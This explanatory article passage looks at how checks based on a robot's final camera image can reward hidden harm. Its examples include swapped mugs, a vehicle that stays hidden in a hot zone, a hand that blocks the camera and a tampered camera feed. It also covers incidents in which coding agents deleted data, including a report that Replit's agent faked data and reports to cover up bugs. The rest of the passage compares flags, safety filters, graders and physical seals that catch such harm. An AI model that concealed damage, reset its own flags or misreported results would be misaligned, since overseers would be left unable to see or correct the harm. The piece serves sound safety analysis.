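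Planning further ahead can also prevent harm. The planner may predict that a mug placed near the edge of the shelf will fall, and if the result would show in the final image, it will choose another spot. In this example, longer planning reduces harm that shows in the final image and increases harm that the robot can easily hide from it.

### Training and selection by appearance

A final-image check can favor hidden damage even when the robot does not use it to plan its movements. Suppose a manufacturer uses the check only to choose between two versions of its robot. One version breaks 50 mugs in 1,000 runs and leaves the shards in view, so 950 runs pass. The other breaks 100 mugs and replaces them all, so all 1,000 runs pass. The manufacturer picks the version that breaks twice as many mugs, even though neither version was built to hide anything.

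Lang and colleagues analyse the same problem for systems trained on human judgments. They define the overestimation error of a run as

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

where $G$ is the true value of the run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value a human expects after seeing only the observations. Suppose a run is worth 0 with an intact mug and −5 with a broken one, whatever the robot does afterwards. If the shards stay in view, the human also expects −5 and the error is 0. If the robot has replaced the mug and the human believes all went well, the error is 5.

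Training on such judgments rewards $G_{\text{obs}}$. The team proves that if each state determines what the human observes, a policy trained to do best on these judgments is either truly the best one or has at least one of two faults. It may inflate the human's estimate, as the swapped mug does, or it may give up some real performance to look good, for example by holding the mug up to the camera for ten seconds. In a small experiment based on their software assistant, training led the assistant to hide error messages.

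The result assumes that the human doesn't know the policy that produced the run. If the human knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their judgments would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### A vehicle that stays in the hot zone

Kim and colleagues, who ran the wax and rice experiments, also built a simulation in which a learned safety policy avoids evidence of harm. A vehicle drives on a flat surface with a circular hot zone. It heats up inside the zone and cools twice as fast outside, and it is unsafe when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

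The infrared picture always shows the vehicle's heat, but the colour picture shows no sign of it while the vehicle is inside the zone. If the vehicle has overheated, it looks burnt as soon as it leaves, and it still looks burnt after it has cooled.

The team recorded 4,000 runs with random movements and trained one world model on colour pictures and another on colour and infrared pictures. Inside each model, they trained a safety policy to avoid predicted failures. Each test started with a cool vehicle standing still in the hot zone. The policy with infrared accelerated out of the zone before the vehicle overheated. The colour-only policy stayed in the zone, and the vehicle overheated without ever looking burnt.

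A rough calculation with the kitchen's numbers explains the choice to stay in the zone. Suppose the penalty for looking burnt is 5, and the colour-only model, which cannot tell how hot the vehicle is, gives a 20% chance that it will look burnt on leaving. The average penalty is then 1 for leaving and 0 for staying, because a vehicle inside the zone never looks burnt. The real policy uses the lowest safety estimate along the predicted run instead of an average penalty, but the bias towards staying arises in a similar way.

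A kitchen example would be a robot that knocks over a closed box of wine glasses and then leaves the box shut because opening it might reveal broken glass. The robot can hide any damage this way without cleaning anything up.

The colour-only model looked fairly good on ordinary measures. Given a few frames of a run, it classified about 90% of current states correctly, compared with 98% for the model with infrared. The gap was much larger for the normalised information in single pictures, which was 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared. Most of the colour-only model's mistakes on these recorded runs were false alarms, so a tester who looked only at missed dangers would have found little wrong with it.

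Kim and colleagues designed the simulation to produce this gap. They illustrate the behaviour but do not report how often it occurred. The real arm's failures to lift the wax may have a different cause, since melting wax can become visible while the pan is still on the hotplate.

### The hand and the vault

In work published in 2017, a simulated hand only appeared to grasp a ball, by blocking the camera's view of it. This fits the pattern of concealment, since a hand that plainly missed the ball would get a poor rating. The agent broke nothing, but it hid its failure to do the task. It found this position through training on human judgments, without searching through predicted futures.

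Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss the hand alongside other agents that meet the letter of an objective but miss its purpose. They argue that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a correct objective matters more as algorithms improve. The same concern applies to longer planning when the objective has a loophole, and an objective that depends only on the last view has a large one.

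ARC's thought experiment about the diamond in the vault comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published through ARC in December 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's copy. The thought experiment starts with a setup similar to goal-image planning. A planning algorithm looks for actions whose predicted camera recordings look good, and some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, according to a summary on GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page.

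In the version retold in You On AI Field Guide's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the thief takes the diamond and replaces the camera feed with a recording of it. The view no longer depends on whether the diamond is there, so a planner scored on it would rate a guarded diamond and a recording equally. A small penalty on effort could then lead it to choose the recording.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also suggest that a model may need to represent tampering to predict the footage correctly, even though the footage doesn't show it. Similarly, to predict the clean final picture after a planned swap of mugs, a world model has to predict the steps in between, including views with shards on the counter. A planner with a terminal cost computes these predictions but scores only the last one. An accident leaves no evidence in the predictions, because the model predicted that nothing would break.

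### How far ahead robots plan now

A planner can choose to hide damage by replacing an object only if it predicts far enough ahead to include the whole replacement. Most published robots that plan toward a goal image do not predict that far ahead. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) tested a real robot arm that planned two movements ahead and carried out one before planning again. Given a photograph of the finished task, the planner failed all 80 trials of placing cups, bowls and a pencil case into containers. It never got past the stage where reaching and grasping make the view less like the goal image.

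The same barrier prevents concealment. Suppose opening the cupboard raises the cost of the view from 5 to 6, and putting out the replacement mug lowers it only much later. A planner that looks two movements ahead will then leave the door closed and the shards where they are.

Sub-goal pictures remove part of this barrier. V-JEPA 2-AC needed them for pick-and-place, and people had to supply them. *PILOT* instead used a video model to generate a short video of the task from the first camera frame and a written instruction. Six frames from the video serve as sub-goals, with two movements for each. This raised success from 0% to 55.0%, and starting each search from the suggestions of a trained robot policy raised it to 68.8%. The policy alone succeeded in 13.8% of trials.

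All six pictures come from a film made before the robot moves. If the mug broke halfway through, the remaining pictures would still show a whole mug, and the robot would have about six movements left to match them. That is probably too few to open a cupboard but could be enough to pick up a second mug nearby.

The two-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* needs neither hand-made pictures nor a video model, and it completes pick-and-place from one goal image in most trials. Its upper level learned from robot clips of up to 4 seconds and predicts in longer time steps, which made it more accurate than the lower level beyond about 1.5 seconds. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, success still fell from 89% when the goal was 25 steps away to 61% at 75 steps. Without the upper level, it fell from 84% to 17%.

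Other recent systems also use pictures to plan further ahead. *Dream What I Can* (2026) describes a planner that generates a few widely spaced sub-goal images and searches among them. The planner is trained to favour images that the robot can reach and that help with the task. This search could in principle consider a picture of an open cupboard, which a two-movement planner never gets to. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026), a model that predicts hand movements for arranging blocks still relied on a picture for each stage of a longer task. Without those pictures, placement errors accumulated.

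Robots no longer need people to make sub-goals for pick-and-place, but the robots in these experiments still perform one short task at a time. Replacing a broken mug would require sweeping, opening a door, finding another mug and placing it, which would take perhaps a minute. The world model would also need to have learned what sweeping does to shards. Current goal-image robots are therefore more likely to cause invisible harm through accident or indifference than through such a long plan. The most plausible way for one to swap a mug today is an accident followed by an ordinary attempt to reach the goal image. This requires only a robot that replans and a second mug within reach, though none of these experiments tested it.

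### Reported losses in software

A real case of a system masking a loss might appear first in software agents, which already carry out much longer sequences of actions than robot arms do. In the closest reported case, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

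The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the deletion came after Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The article lists a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error. The order of events therefore doesn't support the claim in some accounts that the agent invented data to hide the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, makes that claim and describes the data loss as permanent.

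When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and told him he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion but did not address the fake data in his statements in Fortune.

Lemkin's complaint about the bugs, if accurate, fits the pattern of concealment, because a visible fault would count against the agent and invented results would hide it. But the complaint is one user's account, and it does not show that the agent foresaw that the results would hide the fault. It also concerns faults in a program, and neither article reports that invented records replaced deleted ones.

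A more recent case was an accident. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to Sottiaux, this mostly happened when users gave OpenAI's coding tool Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. He mentions no attempt by the model to replace the files or hide the loss.

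Neither case involves a lookalike replacing a lost object. This is weak evidence that such substitutions do not happen, because users would have to report them, and after a successful substitution the user would not know that anything was missing.

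## Checks that look at the whole course of events

Without reports from users, evidence of a swap has to come from a record made during the run. The simplest such record is a memory flag, a single stored value that starts at 0, changes to 1 when something breaks, and never changes back.

### A flag that never goes back to 0

Let $b_t = 1$ if a detector reports a breakage at step $t$, and $b_t = 0$ otherwise. The update rule for the flag $m$ is

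$$m_0 = 0, \qquad m_{t+1} = \max(m_t,\ b_t)$$

The final-image check then gets a second condition:

$$\text{pass} \iff D(O(s_T),\, g) \le \theta \ \text{ and } \ m_T = 0$$

The flag's last value, $m_T$, depends on every step, so checking it at the end checks a condition on the whole path. If the robot breaks the mug and shelves a lookalike, the last view still matches the goal image, but $m_T$ is 1 and the run fails. The same rule covers conditions on the order of steps, such as the timed conditions in IS-Bench, if the detector reports any risky action whose precondition does not hold.

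A planner can also use the flag. With the invented penalties for the kitchen, a planner that predicted the replacement had an expected penalty of 0.40 for carrying the mug carefully and only 0.32 for carrying it fast. Suppose a run that ends with the flag at 1 receives an additional penalty of 5. The expected penalty for carrying the mug fast is then 0.20 + 0.1 × (1.2 + 5) = 0.82, so the planner carries it carefully. Any flag penalty above 0.8 has this effect, provided the world model predicts the breakages. After one breakage, the flag is already at 1, so a second breakage adds no flag penalty. A counter, $m_{t+1} = m_t + b_t$, avoids this.

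The rule needs a detector that works at the moment of harm, and the detector's errors add up over a run. If it checks 200 steps and gives a false alarm at 0.1% of them, about 18% of harmless runs end with the flag at 1. Suppose it also catches 80% of breakages, and 50 of 1,000 runs contain one. The rule then fails about 42 of the 50 harmful runs, two of them only because of a false alarm. About 1% of the runs that pass contain a breakage, compared with 5% of all runs. But about 172 harmless runs also fail, so four out of five failed runs are harmless. Requiring two reports in a row would remove most false alarms, but the detector would then miss shocks that last only one control step.

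The rule also needs a record that the robot cannot reset. If the flag is a line in a file that the robot's software can edit, a bug can clear it, and a system that scores better with the flag at 0 may learn to clear it. It is safer to keep the record on a separate device that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. Even then, a planner can keep the flag at 0 by letting things break where the detector does not reach.

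### Rules that need more memory

A reward function is Markov if the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines three ways of stating what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that for each of the three, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

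A Markov reward can penalise a breakage as it happens, but it fails when the right action depends on an earlier event that the state does not record. Suppose a robot rinses either raw chicken or lettuce, and the sink looks the same afterwards. The robot should disinfect the sink after the chicken but not waste disinfectant after the lettuce. Let $r_D$ be the reward for disinfecting a sink that looks like this, and $r_S$ the reward for skipping it. Disinfecting after the chicken requires $r_D > r_S$, and skipping it after the lettuce requires $r_S > r_D$, so no Markov reward can produce the right action in both cases.

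The missing piece is a memory of the chicken, but a permanent flag would be wrong here, because disinfecting the sink does solve the problem. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2018, allow memory that can change in both directions. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states $u$, and a labelling function $L$ that reports events such as "chicken in the sink". Two rules use these events:

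$$u_{t+1} = \delta\big(u_t,\ L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \rho\big(u_t,\ L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

The rule $\delta$ gives the next memory state and $\rho$ gives the reward. For the sink, a machine with two memory states is enough (the rewards are invented):

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Robot rinses chicken | Contaminated | 0 |
| Clean | Robot disinfects the sink | Clean | −0.1 |
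| Contaminated | Robot disinfects the sink | Clean | 0 |
| Contaminated | Robot rinses lettuce | Contaminated | −5 |

The breakage flag is a reward machine with two memory states, and once it enters the second it stays there. The reward is Markov again if the state includes the memory, so ordinary learning methods work on the pair $(s, u)$. Adding memory makes the problem larger, since ten independent yes-or-no memories give 1,024 combinations. Someone also has to write the machine and supply the labelling function, and even a machine with perfect rules misses any event that the labelling function does not detect.

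### Monitors that step in before the failure

A flag records a breakage but does not prevent it. Latent safety filters, a family of learned monitors, try to predict failures in a world model and override the robot's actions in time. They work as follows:

1. People look at recorded images and label each one as safe or failed.
2. A classifier learns a margin $\ell$ from these labels. The margin is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
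3. A second network learns a safety value, which estimates the worst margin that the robot will meet from now on if it does its best to avoid failure.
4. During a run, the filter predicts the state after the next planned action. If the safety value there is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

Without the discounting that training adds, the safety value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

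where $f(s,a)$ is the state after action $a$.

This minimum resembles the memory flag, but it covers future steps instead of past ones. Suppose the margins over five steps are 0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, because a mug broke at the third step and the robot then swept up. The lowest margin of the run is negative, and the flag would be 1. But $V$ at the fifth step depends only on that state and what can follow it, so it can be positive again. A tester who wants a record of the damage has to store the lowest margin so far.

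Stopping a robot can also ruin its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. A filter that switched between the normal policy and the fallback prevented the spill but also kept the arm from lifting the bag. The team traced this to the classifier's margin, which jumps abruptly from safe to failed, so nearly all actions look equally good until just before failure.

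This version learns a smoother margin from the same labels. It then picks the action closest to the robot's proposal that keeps the safety value from falling too fast. With a limit of 0.9, for example, a value of 1.0 can fall no lower than 0.9 in one step. The arm completed the task safely in 80% of trials, up from 38%.

The method assumes that a person can recognise a failure from the observation alone. If a mug breaks behind the counter, the person labels the frame as safe, and the monitor learns to treat similar frames as safe. The colour-only monitor in the wax experiment also lacked the information it needed. Training also requires recorded failures, so someone has to spill several bags first.

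### A picture of what must not happen

Most such filters learn one kind of failure in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with an image, just as a goal image specifies the task. The filter overrides actions that would make the scene too similar to that image.

Closeness is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Conformal calibration, which also set the threshold for the rice, limits how similar a scene may become to the forbidden image. With a setting of 0.1, the threshold should recognise at least 90% of the scenes that people would count as the same failure. The filter does not need retraining for each new forbidden image, because any image from the world model's data can serve as one during training.

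The team tested the filter on a real robot arm, which a person steered to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. The forbidden picture showed the chocolates in a particular area. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas and replayed them with the filter on, and the chocolates were too close to the forbidden area in less than 2% of states. Three filters that each covered one fixed area missed a forbidden spot between two of those areas, but the single adjustable filter recognised it.

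Ordinary embeddings worked poorly for this comparison. In a simulated driving task, the filter needed an extra network to make similarity between embeddings reflect distance between positions. If the paper's false-positive rate counts unsafe states that the filter rated safe, as it appears to, the filter missed 48% of unsafe states without the extra network and 8.2% with it. The similarity labels for the chocolates also came from positions, so that test shows that the filter can learn where objects must not be, but not whether it could learn that the chocolates must not be cracked.

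Forbidding a picture of shards on the floor could protect the mug if the camera covered the floor and the world model's training data included shards. Agrawal and colleagues list this dependence on training data as a limitation, along with the need for many labels. No forbidden picture can rule out the finished swap, because it would have to show a white mug on a shelf, just as the goal image does. Similarly, forbidding a picture of a closed coffee jar would rule out full jars as well as empty ones.

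### Counting collisions and slips

A tester can also change what counts as success without changing the robot's behaviour. *RLMM-Flow* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored a wheeled robot with an arm that had to bring its gripper to a target position in a cluttered room. A run succeeds only if the gripper ends within 4 centimetres and 20 degrees of the target and the robot has not hit anything or broken a limit on its movement along the way. A run also fails if the gripper reaches the target and then drifts away.

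The team also trained the robot on the whole path. At each step, the reward penalizes any part of the robot that comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle. The table compares this policy with the one it started from, which had only imitated successful examples.

| Setting | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms from training | 35% | 46% | 25% | 12% |
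| New simulated rooms | 22% | 38% | 45% | 32% |
| Real rooms (100 trials) | 16% | 32% | 19% | 9% |

Success rose even though the training also penalised collisions, so being more careful did not make the robot complete fewer tasks. These rates do not show how many runs with collisions still reached the target, so they cannot be used to work out how many more runs a check of the final position would have passed.

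A collision is not always harmful. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark with eight tasks for two-armed robots, counts three kinds of contact event per run: collisions between parts of the robot, collisions with the surroundings, and slips, in which a held object unintentionally leaves the gripper. People steering the robot by remote control averaged 6.4 collisions with the surroundings in successful runs of a valve-turning task. A rule that failed every run with a collision would reject many of these successful runs.

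The counts still add information that success rates lack. The policy with the highest success rate led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. In a block-stacking task, two policies succeeded in 4% and 6% of runs, but one averaged 23.6 collisions between the robot's own parts and the other averaged 2.0.

The kitchen example starts with a slip, so a slip counter would flag the run before the mug reached the floor. In the tray-lifting task, the most successful policy succeeded in 32% of runs and averaged 0.92 slips per run. But a low count can also mean that the robot rarely holds anything. The block-stacking policy with a 4% success rate had no slips. The counts also come from a simulator that registers every contact, while a real robot would need force or touch sensors. A slip onto a cushion also counts the same as a slip onto tiles.

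### Grading how a successful run went

Counts treat each event as equally serious, but a grade can reflect how far a run strayed from good practice. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, derive such a grade from 30 successful scripted runs in simulation. Their software compares the positions and angles of the objects and the gripper at each stage of the task. Where the runs barely differ, as in the alignment of a peg with its hole, it infers that precision matters. A new run incurs a cost only when it deviates there by more than a tolerance, which the software also takes from the scripted runs. The grade is

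$$Q = \gamma\, e^{-\bar c/2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost per frame, and $\gamma$ is 1 if the objects end in the right positions and 0 otherwise.

In one test, the robot deliberately tilted a can while carrying it and straightened it before putting it down, so a final image would show the same upright can each time. The average grade fell from 0.99 without a tilt to 0.94 at 10 degrees and 0.65 at 45 degrees.

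Fifteen people also rated videos of 105 runs by three learned policies. The grades had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the people's average ratings (1 would mean the same ordering of runs). Among the 81 successful runs, the correlation was 0.61. The second figure matters more here because a test of the final state can already separate successes from failures.

Because the method averages the cost over all frames, a short event barely lowers the grade. If one frame out of 200 has a cost of 10 and the others have none, the average cost is 0.05 and the grade is 0.98. A cost of 1 in half the frames gives a grade of 0.78. A knock that cracks a mug can therefore lower the grade less than a clumsy but harmless way of carrying it. The method also works only for rigid objects and depends on accurate estimates of their positions. It gives a low grade to any good technique that is missing from the scripted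 runs.

### Judges that watch the video

A vision-language model can judge a video without scripted runs or position estimates. Genua and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-VL-32B the same criteria as their human raters and asked it to score each run from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated with the raters' scores at 0.28 over all runs and 0.05 among successes. It gave all 14 successful placements of a can the same score.

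Another judge, which estimates how much progress the robot is making towards the goal, reached 0.50 over all runs and 0.25 among successes. Such a judge is especially weak at detecting replacements, because taking a second mug from the cupboard is progress towards a mug on the shelf. It might lower the score for the time lost, but it would do the same after a harmless pause.

A person looking at the last frame can miss errors as well. People had visually inspected 360 remote-controlled runs on a real arm and judged all of them successful, but the software gave 13 of them a grade of 0 because an object was slightly out of place at the end. These errors show that visual inspection is a looser standard than measurement.

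Another approach is to check each step instead of the whole video. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model controls a robot by choosing tools such as "pick up". After every manipulation, the surrounding software runs an evaluator that compares the result with a short description of how the world should look if the step succeeded. The language model cannot skip this check or read the description. Thea also keeps a list of objects with names such as "cup_2", and a manipulation changes the list only if the evaluator confirms the result. A state comparison needs such names to detect a swap, although a lookalike could still receive the name of the mug it replaced.

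If the evaluator reports a failure, the robot can try again. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, $\alpha$ the chance that the evaluator is right, and $k$ the maximum number of attempts. A step then ends in a real success with probability

$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

where $r$ is the chance of a retry after an attempt. With $p = 0.85$, $k = 5$ and an evaluator that is right 95% of the time, $p^*$ is 0.991. A task of ten steps succeeds about 91% of the time, compared with 20% if the robot has only one attempt at each step.

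Retries make a final check less informative about damage. Suppose one failed attempt in ten breaks something and a spare is always available. About one task in six would include a breakage, but most of those tasks would still end in success. The evaluator's list of failed attempts is a better place to look for damage than the final result. Like the memory flag, the list has to be kept after the task succeeds.

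### Seals, tags and counts

Simple physical records can show what happened behind a closed cupboard door, even though video analysis cannot, because they do not depend on a view of the event.

**Counts.** If the household counts its mugs before and after a run, it will notice that one is missing, unless the replacement came from outside the home. Counting after every run is tedious, but a monthly count would also help. With one run a day and a breakage in one of every 20 runs on average, a month has a 79% chance of including at least one breakage, so the first count would usually reveal the problem long before the spares ran out. For coffee or gas, the household can weigh the container or read the meter instead.

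**Tags.** A number under each mug, or a radio tag that a reader in the shelf can detect, distinguishes mugs that look identical. It shows which mug came out of the cupboard without any footage of the inside, and it would reveal the swapped sample tubes. A tag does not show whether its object is intact. A radio tag might still be detectable on a shard in the bin, so the household has to check that each tag is where it should be.

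**Seals.** A paper strip across the lid of a jar tears when someone opens it, and the tear remains as a record of the opening. Numbering the strips prevents a robot from replacing a torn one unnoticed. Seals suit things that should stay closed, such as a medicine box, but not a coffee jar that the family opens every morning. A seal also stays whole if the robot drops the jar without opening it.

Shock labels record some of those falls. Couriers stick them on fragile parcels, and a blow above a certain strength permanently turns the label red. Some vaccine vials carry a similar label that darkens with heat and stays dark when the vial cools. Such labels help a final-image check because they make a past event visible in the last view, for example when a shock label is clear in the goal image and red at the end. The label covers only a few patches of the picture, however, so an average over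 the whole view could hide the change, as it does with a crack. Software should compare the label separately.

All of these records require work before the run, because a later count or weight is of little use without an earlier one. Someone other than the robot should keep them, because a robot that updates the inventory itself could record a broken mug as being in the dishwasher, either by mistake or because it learned to in training.

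### Which check can catch which harm

Using several checks together catches more damage and substitution, but it also raises more false alarms. If five independent checks each failed 5% of harmless runs, about 23% of harmless runs would fail at least one check. A household might therefore use a tag for the heirloom cup and a monthly count for the ordinary mugs, rather than every check for every object.

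The table entries assume that each check works as intended. "Sub-goal images" means comparing the view with a picture at several points in the run.

| Harm | Last image | Sub-goal images | Video | Extra sensors | Physical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, such as a spill that the robot wipes up | No | Only if a comparison falls during the spill | Yes, if it happens in view | Yes, if they record throughout and respond to the event | Only with a label that keeps the mark |
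| Hidden damage, such as an empty jar | No | No | Only if the cause was in view | Yes, with the right sensor, such as a scale | Yes, with an earlier weight or a seal |
| Too small for the score, such as a hairline crack | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, if the knock is visible | Sometimes, from the force of the knock | Sometimes, with a shock label |
| Lookalike swapped in view | No | No | Yes, if software follows each object without a gap | Rarely, because identical objects give the same readings | Yes, with tags |
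| Lookalike swapped out of view | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes, with tags; a count works only if a mug is missing |
| **False alarms** | Few with a loose threshold, many with a strict one | More, because good routes can differ from the pictures | Many over a long run, unless each step's error rate is tiny | Many where the task requires contact or heat | Few, but normal use also breaks seals and changes counts |
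| **Labelling and preparation** | One picture per task | Several pictures per task | Labelled failures, or a name for each object | A limit for each sensor, or labelled runs | A tag, seal or count for each object before the run |
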